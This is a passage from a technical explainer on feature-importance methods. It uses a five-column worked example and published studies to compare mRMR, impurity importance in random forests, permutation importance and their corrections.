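The target Y in the five-column example is numeric, but mutual information still applies. For two normal variables with correlation r, mutual information is −½·log₂(1 − r²) bits. If the noise is normal, Y is close enough to normal for this formula, which gives about 0.21 bits for X1 and 0.16 for X2.

On its own, neither X3 nor X4 gives any information about Y, but together they give about 0.21 bits, the same as X1. After a tree splits on X3, splitting on X4 gains about 0.21 bits in each branch.

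An algorithm that picks one column at a time has no reason to split on X3. On a table with only X3 and X4 and perfectly balanced data, every test would have zero gain, so C4.5 would stop. In a real sample the gains are slightly above zero, but the random column X5 has 199 possible thresholds on 200 rows and X3 has only one, so X5 will usually have the better split. Random forests that add up the gains of many trees inherit this bias.

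### Relevance minus redundancy: mRMR

X2 has the opposite problem, a good score for information that X1 already supplies. Ideally, an analyst would compute the information that a whole set of columns has about the target, but ten yes-or-no columns already have 1,024 combinations, far too many to estimate from a few hundred rows. Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information*, proposed a substitute that needs only pairs of variables, called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of feature selection methods, uses this step-by-step version:

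score(Xᵢ) = I(Xᵢ; Y) − (1/|S|) · Σ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ)

S is the set of columns already chosen, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over its members. The method starts with the column that has the most information about the target, then repeatedly adds the remaining column with the highest score.

In the five-column example, mRMR picks X1 first. X2 then has a relevance of 0.16 bits but shares 1.20 bits with X1, so its score is −1.03. X3, X4 and X5 all score 0, so mRMR chooses arbitrarily among them before it takes X2. It accounts for the redundancy but misses the interaction, because it never measures the information that two columns jointly provide about the target.

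The penalty is milder for two separate measurements of the same class, such as Guyon and Elisseeff's pair of noisy features. Because the two features are independent within each class, neither can carry more information about the other than about the class. The second feature's score therefore cannot be negative, and mRMR still ranks it above a random column.

*KGroups* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier method by Battiti and lists many variants that measure relevance and redundancy differently, including one that uses the F-statistic and Pearson's correlation. When it uses mutual information, mRMR remains vulnerable to columns with many values. On the weather table it would pick the day label first. Every other column would then have a negative score, because the day label determines them all. Outlook would rank third of the remaining four, behind Humidity and Wind, which have less entropy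 and so share less information with the day label.

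## Gain summed over a random forest: how a meaningless column scores high

Information gain scores a column at a single split. A random forest contains hundreds of trees with many splits each, so an analyst can measure a column's importance by adding up the gains of all the splits that use it. Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests in 2001, proposed this score alongside permutation importance. It takes almost no extra computation, because the training algorithm calculates every gain anyway. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019) describes it as the default for almost every tree-based model in Python. However, it can rank a column of random numbers above columns that matter.

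### How a forest grows and how the gains add up

A single tree can change a lot when a few training rows change. A forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees, each grown with some randomness:

1. Draw n rows at random, with replacement, from the n training rows. Some rows appear several times in this bootstrap sample, and about a third do not appear at all. These left-out rows are the tree's out-of-bag rows.
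2. Put the sampled rows into one node, the root, and pick a random subset of the columns.
3. Try every threshold on each column in the subset, and split the node in two at the threshold that lowers the impurity most.
4. Repeat with a fresh random subset at each new node, until the nodes are pure or too small to split.

The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees for a class label, and their average for a number.

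Impurity measures how mixed the targets in a node are. For classes with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it can be the entropy or the Gini index, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is the probability that two rows drawn at random (with replacement) have different classes. For a numerical target it is usually the variance. If a node t with n_t rows splits into a left node L and a right node R, the impurity i falls by

Δ(t) = i(t) − (n_L/n_t)·i(L) − (n_R/n_t)·i(R)

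The drop in impurity from a split is called information gain when impurity is measured by entropy. It can also be measured by the Gini index, which is 0.459 for the 14 mornings in Quinlan's weather table. Splitting on whether the sky is overcast separates four suitable mornings from ten others, of which five are suitable. This lowers the weighted average index to 0.357, a drop of 0.102.

The impurity importance of a column is then

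Imp(Xⱼ) = (1/T) · Σ over the T trees · Σ over the nodes t that split on Xⱼ · (n_t/n) · Δ(t)

The factor n_t/n gives a split near the root, which affects many rows, more weight than one further down.

### An interaction that one-column scores miss

In the five-column example, splitting X1 at 0 produces two halves whose average Y is 0.798 and −0.798, so the variance falls by 0.798² = 0.637. The best split on X2 lowers it by 0.516. Splits on X3 and X4 do not lower it, which is consistent with every one-column score in the earlier sections.

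If a tree splits on X3 anyway, X4 becomes informative in both branches, as with information gain. A split on X4 then separates rows that average +1 from rows that average −1, which reduces the variance by 1.0. No split on X1 reduces it that much, so the tree will split on X4 as soon as X4 is in the random subset.

The random subsets make the first split on X3 possible. If the algorithm draws two of the five columns at each node, one subset in ten consists of X3 and X4 alone, and the tree has to split on one of them. If the algorithm considered all five columns at every node, X1 would have the best split at the root, and the tree would split on X3 only because of a chance imbalance in a smaller node.

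The order of the splits determines which column gets the credit. In a tree that splits on X3 and then on X4, X4 has an importance of 1.0 and X3 has none, although the two matter equally. Only averaging over many trees evens this out. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) proves that impurity importance divides the target's variance cleanly among the columns if they are independent and do not interact. Otherwise, Scornet calls the importance ill-defined.

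### What the score measures with unlimited data

In 2013, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, worked out what the sum converges to in an idealised forest. They assumed that all columns and the target are categorical, that there are unlimited rows and infinitely many trees, and that each tree is totally randomised. In such a tree, every node splits on a column picked at random from those not yet used above it, with one branch per category, until the branch has used every column. For p columns, their formula amounts to

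Imp(Xⱼ) = (1/p) · Σ, for k = 0 to p − 1, of the average of I(Xⱼ; Y | B) over all sets B of k other columns

Here I(Xⱼ; Y | B) is the information that Xⱼ adds about the target once the columns in B are known. Because the splits come in random order, a column is equally likely to take any position on a branch, and for each position, every set of other columns that could precede it is equally likely. The formula therefore averages what the column adds over all possible orders. The same average defines the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, and *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) discusses this connection.

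When the target is whether the two coins differ, each coin adds 0 bits if it comes first and 1 bit if it comes second, so each has an importance of half a bit. These add up to the full bit that the coins jointly give about the target. Louppe and his co-authors proved that the importances always add up in this way. They also proved that a column has zero importance only if it adds nothing to any set of other columns, and that adding such a column leaves the other scores unchanged.

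The formula also holds with variance as the impurity. The theorem does not cover numerical columns, but cutting X1 and X2 into very many narrow categories gives the figures in the right-hand column below. X1 lowers the variance by 1 if the tree splits on it before X2 and by 0.19 if it splits on it after, for an average of 0.595.

| Column | Variance reduction of the best split at the root | Importance in totally randomised trees |
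|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.637 | 0.595 |
| X2 | 0.516 | 0.405 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 2, the variance that the columns can explain. Each score averages a column's marginal association, its conditional association and everything in between. X2 therefore scores 0.405 although it adds nothing once X1 is known.

Ordinary forests do not pick columns at random, so their scores differ from those the formula gives. Louppe and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-segment display, as on a digital clock, where the trees predict which of ten digits is shown from the state of the seven lights. In totally randomised trees, the lower left light has the highest importance, 0.658 bits, and the lower right light, which is off only for the digit 2, has the lowest, 0.221. When the trees choose the best of all seven lights at each node, these scores become 0.835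 and 0.120, and the top light falls from fifth place to sixth. The researchers call this effect masking: the strongest columns always come near the root, so the trees never measure how informative the weaker ones are on their own. Masking would affect X2 in the same way, and its strength depends on the size of the random subsets.

### Columns with many values

The theorem gives X5 a score of zero because it assumes unlimited rows. With limited rows, impurity importance inherits information gain's bias toward columns with many values. To measure this bias, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated tables with 120 rows, a two-class target and five independent features: one continuous normal variable and four categorical variables with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories.

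In one experiment, none of the five features was related to the target, so a good measure should have treated them alike. Over 1,000 simulated tables, the trees in a standard forest split more often on features with more categories. Gini importance (impurity importance computed with the Gini index) was even more biased, favouring the continuous feature and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five features, but varied much more from table to table for those with many categories, so such a feature could score high by chance in any one table.

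In another experiment, only the two-category feature affected the probability of the class. Even when that probability was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, Gini importance did not identify the feature as informative. The feature's average score was only slightly higher than in the experiment without any signal. Permutation importance did better, though its performance depended on the type of forest.

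| Class probability in the two categories | Informative feature ranked first: standard forest | Informative feature ranked first: corrected forest | Error rate: standard forest | Error rate: corrected forest | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 45% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% | 48.2% | 45.8% | 40% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 35% |
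| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% | 40.3% | 33.8% | 30% |

With the weakest signal, the standard forest ranked the informative feature first in 19% of the tables, no better than picking one of the five at random. The bias also raises prediction error, because the trees waste splits on irrelevant features.

Strobl and colleagues traced the bias to two causes. One is the way each tree chooses its splits, because features with more categories have more chances of a high gain by luck. A two-category feature can divide the rows in one way, a four-category feature in seven, and a 20-category feature in 524,287.

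The other cause is the bootstrap. The researchers ran chi-squared tests, which check whether a categorical feature and the target are related, on features unrelated to the target. On the original tables, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. On bootstrap samples of the same tables, they shifted toward zero. Leaving out some rows and repeating others exaggerates small accidental differences, especially in features with many categories, where each category has few rows. A larger table does not help, because the bootstrap sample grows with it.

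Their remedy deals with both causes. The function *cforest*, in the R package *party*, grows conditional inference trees, which choose the column for each split by the p-value of a test of association. The test accounts for the number of categories. The algorithm then looks for the best way to split the chosen column. Each tree also has to use about 63% of the rows, drawn without replacement, because *cforest* still favoured features with many categories when it used the bootstrap. The corrected forest in the table uses both changes.

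The researchers then reanalysed data on RNA editing. In plant mitochondria, some of the C bases in RNA turn into U after the RNA is copied from DNA. The data cover 876 sites in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, and the task is to predict whether a site is edited. The features are the 40 neighbouring bases, the site's position within its three-base codon, and two continuous measures of folding energy. Over 100 random splits into training and test rows, the standard forest misclassified an average of 29.0% of the test sites and the corrected one 27.9%. Permutation importance identified much the same features in both, but the scores of irrelevant features were noisier in the standard forest. The corrected forest took 4.8 seconds on this table, compared with 0.2 for the standard one. The correction is unnecessary if all features are of the same type, as in most gene expression tables.

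### Deep trees and the noise in the target

A split never raises impurity, so even a split that only fits noise adds to some column's score. If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, the scores add up to the entire variance of the target in the training sample. In the five-column example that variance is about 4, of which the columns can explain only 2. About half of the total importance would come from fitting noise, and X5 would get a share of it.

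Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a limit on the total score of irrelevant columns. On average it is at most proportional to

d · log(n·p) / m

where d is the maximum depth of the trees, m the minimum number of rows in a leaf, n the number of rows and p the number of columns. Deep trees with small leaves therefore have the largest bias. The researchers tested this on simulated tables with 1,000 rows and 50 columns, five of them relevant. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant column scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, which is 0.5 for guessing. To make the task hard, they gave the relevant columns few categories. For a two-class target and fully grown trees, impurity importance had an AUC of 0.12, so it nearly always ranked the wrong columns higher. With at least 100 rows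 per leaf, the AUC was 0.63.

In the scikit-learn mailing list thread *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance*, Louppe (2018) defended impurity importance on similar grounds. He argued that the score is unbiased if the trees split totally at random and a minimum node size keeps them from splitting on noise, conditions that few people use when growing forests.

*Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) explains why chance gains go mainly to continuous columns. In a node with n rows, a continuous column has n − 1 possible splits. If the column is unrelated to the target, its largest accidental reduction in variance, multiplied by n, grows without limit as n increases, though very slowly. For a column with a fixed number of categories, the same quantity stays bounded. If all the columns are irrelevant and there are enough rows, the first split will therefore almost certainly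 be on a continuous column. In the five-column example with 200 rows, a rough calculation gives a typical reduction at the root of about 0.1 for X5 and an average of about 0.02 for X3.

The bias also affects columns that matter. Li and Melikechi take a target equal to X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z is +1 or −1, and all three terms have a variance of 1, so X and Z matter equally. A fully grown tree can split on Z only once along each branch, so all the remaining variance, including the noise, goes to X's score. As the number of rows grows, X's share of the total score approaches 2/3 and Z's approaches 1/3.

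### Scoring the splits on out-of-bag rows

This bias is a form of overfitting, since the same rows choose each split and then measure how good it was. The correction by Zhou and Hooker uses the out-of-bag rows as a check. For a class label it works as follows:

1. Grow the forest as usual, and record the class shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the training rows in every node.
2. Send each tree's out-of-bag rows through the tree, and record their class shares p′₁, p′₂ and so on in the same nodes.
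3. Replace the Gini index of each node, 1 − Σpᵢ², with 1 − Σpᵢ·p′ᵢ.
4. Calculate the drop in impurity at each split from these new values, still weighting the nodes by their training rows.
5. Add up the drops for each column and average over the trees, as before.

Suppose a node has equal numbers of two classes, and a split divides it into two equally large branches. The left branch has class shares of 80% and 20%, and the right branch has the reverse. The ordinary Gini index falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18. If the column is meaningless, the out-of-bag rows will be about half and half in both branches. The new index is then 1 − 0.8·0.5 − 0.2·0.5 = 0.5 in each branch, so the drop is 0. If the out-of-bag rows have the same class shares as the training rows, the drop stays at 0.18. If their shares are 40% and 60% on the left and the reverse on the right, the drop is −0.06. Because the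 drop can be negative, lucky and unlucky splits on a meaningless column can cancel out.

Recalculating the ordinary index on the out-of-bag rows does not work. Any split that leaves different class shares in its two branches lowers that index, whichever way the shares differ, so the drops are still almost always positive. When Li and colleagues tried this in their simulation, the AUC for fully grown trees rose only from 0.12 to 0.18. Their own correction, which also combines training and out-of-bag rows, reached 0.76, and Zhou and Hooker's reached 0.72.

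For a numerical target, Zhou and Hooker add the drop in squared error on the out-of-bag rows to the drop on the training rows. On average, splitting on a meaningless column lowers the training error and raises the out-of-bag error by the same amount, so the two cancel.

They proved that the corrected score averages zero for a column that is unrelated to the target in every region a tree could cut out of the table. A near copy such as X2 does not meet this condition, so the correction does not remove its score.

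In a simulation with 10 columns, only one, which took two values, carried any signal. In trees up to 10 levels deep, uncorrected impurity importance ranked it last in all 100 repetitions. The corrected score gave it an average rank of 1.55 for a numerical target and 1.69 for a class label. The researchers also added a column of random numbers to US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Uncorrected importance ranked the random column third and also placed a survey weight, which records how many people each respondent represents, in the top three. With the correction, the random column scored close to zero and the survey weight came last.

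The RNA data gave a similar result. The continuous measure of how editing changes the folding energy ranked fourth by impurity importance, and the correction lowered its score considerably. The bases on either side of the site and the other folding energy still ranked highest.

Another approach uses artificial columns, much like the random probes used with correlation, to estimate the accidental part of each score and then subtracts it. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a version that is almost as fast to compute as the uncorrected score and is available in the R package *ranger*.

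### Gain in boosted trees

Boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another, and each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The gain of a split is how much it reduces the loss that the algorithm is minimising. Scikit-learn reports gain for boosted trees in the same way as for forests.

Other libraries offer several scores under similar names. XGBoost can report how many times the trees split on a column, the average gain of those splits, or their total gain. LightGBM counts splits unless the user asks for gain. The choice can change the ranking. A column with one excellent split near the root may have the highest average gain but a low count, while a column of random numbers can be used in many tiny splits deep in the trees. The count is biased toward columns with many values, the same bias Strobl and her co-authors found in forests.

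Boosted trees are usually shallow, which limits how much noise they fit. Scikit-learn's boosted trees are three levels deep by default, while its forests have no depth limit, according to a reviewer's report published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019). In simulations by Li and Melikechi, with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued columns and a linear signal, XGBoost's importance had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.80 for a random forest. But other tree-based models also favor columns with many values, according to *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers test feature selection methods.

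### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Li and Melikechi propose adding a tiny random number to every value of each categorical column before training, which requires no change to the software. If the categories are 0, 1 and 2 and the added numbers lie between −0.0001 and 0.0001, the categories remain distinct, but the column has as many possible splits as a continuous one. In their example with X and Z, both shares become 1/2. In the simulation with 50 columns, the random forest's AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.94, and on 51 real data sets the prediction error hardly changed.

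They developed the method after noticing a problem in cancer data. The target was 18-month survival in 306 patients with bladder cancer. The features were the activity of 423 microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), the patient's age and the stage of the cancer, which has only three values. Doctors have long known that stage predicts survival, but its median rank over 50 runs of the random forest was 36. With the added noise, stage ranked first in nearly every run. In the simulations, the noise barely changed XGBoost's rankings.

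This method spreads the noise in the target evenly instead of removing it. X and Z now have equal scores, but each score includes half of the noise variance, and a meaningless column would still score above zero. To find out whether a column matters at all, an analyst needs to compare it with shuffled columns or apply a correction such as Zhou and Hooker's.

*cforest* also has a faster successor. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, test each column at a node by shuffling the targets, and stop shuffling once the result is clear. Without early stopping, their forests took 4.0 to 8.4 times as long to train, and the accuracy of models using the selected columns changed by at most 0.006. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 columns, at most ten of them informative, 33% of the splits in these forests used an informative column,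 against 8% in ordinary random forests. The share was 92% when the algorithm considered all columns at every node instead of a random subset.

Testing before splitting can miss interactions, because a node stops splitting if no column in its subset passes the test. If the subset contains only X3 and X4, the tree will usually stop there, since neither column is associated with Y on its own. An ordinary forest would split on one of them and find the interaction at the next node.

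*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) addresses columns that are near copies of each other. It weights the rows in each node differently for each candidate column, aiming to remove the influence of correlated columns before calculating the drop in impurity. *Local MDI+* (2025) addresses individual predictions by calculating a separate importance for each row, using the fact that a column's impurity importance in a tree corresponds to an R² from a linear regression.

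## Permutation importance: shuffling a column that has a near copy

Permutation importance, Breiman's other score for random forests, uses the model's predictions rather than the splits inside the trees. It therefore works for any fitted model, including neural networks and linear regressions. If the model depends on a column, shuffling that column should make the predictions worse.

The calculation has four steps:

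1. Compute the model's loss on rows not used in training.
2. Shuffle one column's values among those rows, leaving the target and all other columns in place.
3. Compute the loss again with the same fitted model.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

As a formula,

PI(Xⱼ) = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where f is the model, L is the loss on a single row, xᵢ is row i, and xᵢ′ is the same row with the value of Xⱼ from another row. The column keeps its overall distribution but loses its connection to the target and to the other columns.

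Breiman's version for forests scores each tree separately on its out-of-bag rows, then averages over the trees. A random column such as X5 could score above zero on training rows only because the model has overfitted to it. Fisher and colleagues prove that scores from the training rows are also reliable if the class of models is simple enough for the number of rows.

The result of a single shuffle also depends partly on chance. To remove this effect, Fisher and colleagues combine every row with the column's value from every other row, which makes 39,800 combinations for 200 rows. For larger tables, they suggest dividing the rows into two halves and swapping the column's values between them, which takes less computation.

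### Two good models of the five-column example

Suppose the model is the true rule, x1 + x3·x4, with a mean squared error of 2. Shuffling X1 replaces x1 with an unrelated value x1′, so the prediction changes by x1 − x1′. Both values have a variance of 1, so the error rises by 2, from 2 to 4. Shuffling X3 changes the prediction by (x3 − x3′)·x4. The square of that change is 0 in half of the rows and 4 in the other half, so the error again rises by 2. The same holds for X4. Shuffling X2 or X5 changes nothing because neither is in the model. The scores for X1 to X5 are therefore 2, 0, 2, 2 and 0.

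Permutation importance detects the interaction that correlation and information gain miss, provided the model has learned it. The scores add up to 6, which is more than the variance of Y, 4, because shuffling either coin spoils the whole product and each coin's score therefore includes the product's full contribution. This means the scores are not shares of a total.

Now take the model ½·x1 + ½·x2 + x3·x4, whose error is 2.05. For a linear model, or any model that adds up separate terms, Fisher and colleagues give a formula that needs no shuffling. With coefficients b1 and b2 for the two near copies, it becomes

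importance of X1 = 2·b1·[Cov(Y, X1) − b2·Cov(X1, X2)]

The product X3·X4 is uncorrelated with X1 and X2, so it drops out of both scores. The score of X1 is 2·½·(1 − ½·0.9) = 0.55, and the score of X2 is 2·½·(0.9 − ½·0.9) = 0.45.

X2 now scores almost as high as X1 because this model uses it. 200 held-out rows are often too few to tell the two models apart, so the scores an analyst reports would depend on which model the training happened to produce.

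Dividing the weight also makes the pair look less important than it is. The scores of X1 and X2 add up to 1.0 in this model, but shuffling the two columns together, with each row's pair of values kept intact, raises the error by 1.9. That is almost as much as the error rises when X1 is shuffled under the true rule.

### The range of reliance over all good models

Fisher and colleagues address this problem by reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a column among all good models in a class. A model counts as good if its loss exceeds that of the reference model by no more than a tolerance the analyst chooses. They call the good models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. They call the range of reliance within this set model class reliance. A low upper limit means that no good model relies heavily on the column, so dropping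 it raises the loss only slightly. A high lower limit means that every good model relies heavily on it.

In the five-column example, among models of the form b1·x1 + b2·x2 + x3·x4 whose error is at most 0.05 above the true rule's, the importance of X1 ranges from 0.55 to 4.35, and that of X2 from about 0 to 0.45. All of these models depend on X1, but some don't use X2. The 4.35 comes from the model 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + x3·x4, which also has an error of 2.05. Its X1 and X2 terms partly cancel on unshuffled rows, and shuffling X1 stops them from doing so.

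The result depends on the tolerance. If the analyst accepts an extra loss of 0.19, the set includes the model 0.9·x2 + x3·x4, which does not use X1, so the lower limit for X1 falls to zero.

Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS by using flexible kernel models with five features to imitate its violent reoffending scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fitted a reference model to 500 defendants and used the other 2,873 to measure reliance, which is the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the loss before. They set the tolerance at 10% of the reference loss.

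| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over all good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge or not | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features raises it by at least 77%. However, the bootstrap intervals for these two ranges, which allow for sampling error, overlap slightly.

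Applying the results from these models to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the set contains a model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. In simulations with linear models and a known true relation, the method's intervals were reliable when that relation was moderately curved and unreliable when it was strongly curved. They were also two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals. Because the police arrest some groups more often than others, the number of prior offences can partly stand in for race, but the analysis counts it among the features that COMPAS may legitimately use.

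### Shuffled rows unlike any real row

Even for a single model, the score can mislead if the shuffled rows are very different from the training rows. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, tested this on simulated data with ten columns and known coefficients:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every column was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The columns were independent except for x1 and x2, whose correlation the researchers set to 0 or 0.9. They generated tables of 2,000 rows and fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression to each. They then ranked the columns by permutation importance.

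With a correlation of 0, all three models ranked the columns in the order of their coefficients, with x1 to x5 tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, although x9 has a larger coefficient. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

In another run, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that both should rank below x3, x4 and x5. They varied the correlation and used tables of 100 to 5,000 rows. In small tables, any correlation made x1 and x2 look more important than the other three columns. Adding rows corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, adding rows helped, but x1 and x2 never dropped to their correct rank.

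Hooker and Mentch attribute the errors to extrapolation, or predicting for rows unlike any in the training data. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the model has no training data on pregnant men. The five-column example has a milder form of the same problem. After X1 is shuffled, it differs from X2 by more than 1.34 in about a third of the rows, compared with about one in 370 of the original rows.

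A model's predictions for such rows depend on how it was built, as a smaller simulation illustrates. The target is x1 plus a little noise, x2 is irrelevant, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.9. The 200 training rows lie along the diagonal of a square, from low values of both columns to high values of both. The shuffled rows fill the whole square, including the two corners that contain no training rows.

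A tree predicts the average target of the training rows in the same leaf. Every leaf contains some training rows, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must also extend to the diagonal, and it may reach either end. In some trees, a row with a high x1 and a low x2 shares a leaf with training rows that have a high x1, and the prediction is about right. In others, it shares a leaf with rows that have a low x2, and therefore a low x1, so the prediction is far too low. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into these corners, which makes the predictions worse and gives x2 a high score although the target does not depend on it.

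Neural networks can make erratic predictions where the two columns differ. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the predictions agreed along the diagonal but diverged in the corners. Shuffling either column moves rows into the corners, where the erratic predictions raise the loss and therefore the importance scores of both columns.

### When shuffling does no harm

The linear regressions got the order right because of a theorem. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch show that the importance of a column, averaged over all shuffles of the training rows, is

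PI(Xⱼ) = 2 · bⱼ² · Var(Xⱼ)

where bⱼ is the fitted coefficient. Correlations with other columns do not appear in it. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every column in the model, so the shuffle adds only the squared change in the prediction, and that change is bⱼ times the difference between two values of the column. A least-squares line also continues straight beyond the data, so if the true relation is linear, the predictions in the empty corners are as good as elsewhere.

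The theorem would give X1 and X2 a score of 2·0.25·1 = 0.5 each, but the model that splits its weight between them is not a least-squares fit. Its errors contain ½·(X1 − X2), which correlates positively with X1 and negatively with X2, so X1 scores 0.55 and X2 scores 0.45.

The theorem removes the bias caused by extrapolation, but correlated columns also make the coefficients uncertain. In a plain linear regression on 200 rows of the five-column example, the coefficient of X2 would typically miss its true value of zero by about 0.28, because the data contain little information for separating X1 from X2. The importance of X2 would then average about 0.16, compared with 0.03 for the random column X5. Hooker and Mentch did not run into this problem because their noise was very small.

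### Shuffling among similar rows, and retraining without the column

Conditional permutation importance, which Strobl and her co-authors applied to the shoe sizes, is one way to avoid impossible rows. Their method uses the forest's split points on the correlated columns to divide the rows into bins, then shuffles the column of interest within each bin.

In the five-column example, X1 equals 0.9·X2 plus a remainder with a variance of 0.19. A new value of X1 that fits the row can change only the remainder. Under the true rule, the prediction therefore changes by the difference between two independent remainders, which has a variance of 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. The conditional importance of X1 is 0.38, compared with 2 for an unrestricted shuffle.

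Leave-one-out importance avoids artificial rows because the analyst retrains the model without the column. Without X1, the best model replaces it with 0.9·X2 and has an error of 2.19, so the importance is 0.19. This is half the conditional score because the retrained model only loses the part of X1 that X2 can't predict, whereas conditional shuffling also adds a random substitute for that part. Hooker and Mentch prove that the same two-to-one ratio holds, up to a small error, for linear models fitted by least squares when the columns depend linearly on each other.

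| Column | Permutation, true rule | Permutation, split model | Conditional permutation, true rule | Conditional permutation, split model | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out scores assume that retraining finds the best possible model. Both alternatives give X2 a score of zero, as a measure of conditional association should. Conditional permutation does so even for the split model, which gives X2 a weight of ½. Since X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known, replacing X2 with a fresh draw given X1 leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, and so any model's average loss stays the same. Conditional permutation therefore cannot detect that a model uses a redundant column.

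The drawback is that X1's importance shrinks too. If the near copies have correlation ρ, X1's conditional importance under the true rule is 2·(1 − ρ²) and its leave-one-out importance is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.99 these are about 0.04 and 0.02. Both shrink because they count only the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict. At ρ = 0.9, X1 has a coefficient of 1 but the same leave-one-out importance as an unrelated column with a coefficient of about 0.44.

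Hooker and Mentch also found this in their ten-column simulation. Conditional permutation, leave-one-out importance and two variants that retrain the model on altered columns all ranked x1 and x2 lower when they were correlated, and gave much the same ranking for forests, neural networks and linear models. Judged by the coefficients, this ranking is as wrong as the forests' original one, but in the opposite direction. They acknowledge the effect and recommend removing or shuffling pairs of columns together, then retraining, to measure each pair's joint importance.

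They also compared the scores on real data, the hourly version of the bicycle rental records, using a random forest that predicted the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by out-of-bag permutation importance, but it ranked low when they shuffled each column and then trained a new forest on the altered table. The drop is probably because the data set also includes the "feels like" temperature, a near copy. Someone who kept only the top columns by the out-of-bag score might have chosen the temperature column instead of the year column, and Hooker and Mentch warn that this could harm the later analysis.

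Ground-based gamma-ray telescopes photograph the faint flashes that particles cause in the atmosphere, and a classifier has to separate the rare gamma rays from a large background of cosmic rays. Its features describe the image, such as its brightness, width and length. One of them, density, is the logarithm of brightness divided by width times length, so shuffling any of these four columns alone creates rows in which density no longer matches the other three. Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, therefore recommend retraining the classifier without each feature in turn. They tried this on simulated data for the ASTRI Mini-Array, a group of nine telescopes, and describe the results as preliminary.

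They measured performance by the share of gamma rays kept, divided by the square root of the share of background kept. With a single telescope, a random forest scored 4.04, and removing the width of the image lowered the score by 1.03. Removing density lowered it by at most about 0.3 with any of their classifiers. Density is a ratio computed exactly from three other columns, so the best possible model would lose nothing without it. But trees have to approximate the division with many splits, so having the ratio as a column can help them a little.

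With several telescopes, the ranking depended on the learning algorithm. Removing width lowered the random forest's score by 1.44 and LightGBM's by 0.13. The most important feature for LightGBM was the image's distance from the centre of the camera, and removing it lowered the score by 1.02. Removing a measure of light concentration left performance unchanged or slightly better, so leave-one-out importance can be zero or negative for a feature that a model uses.

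Fisher and colleagues object that leave-one-out importance compares two different models and so does not describe how much either one relies on the feature. The method also requires one round of training per feature, which is easy with the 11 to 15 features of the telescope data but takes a lot of computation with thousands of genes.

### Restricted shuffles and a test for extrapolation, 2025 and 2026

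The quality of conditional permutation depends on the method that supplies the new values. Binning works with one or two correlated columns, but with many, the bins have to be wide to contain enough rows, which brings back the extrapolation. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the column from the others and shuffling only the residuals (actual minus predicted values). This is exact in the five-column example, because the residuals of X1 are the remainders with a variance of 0.19.

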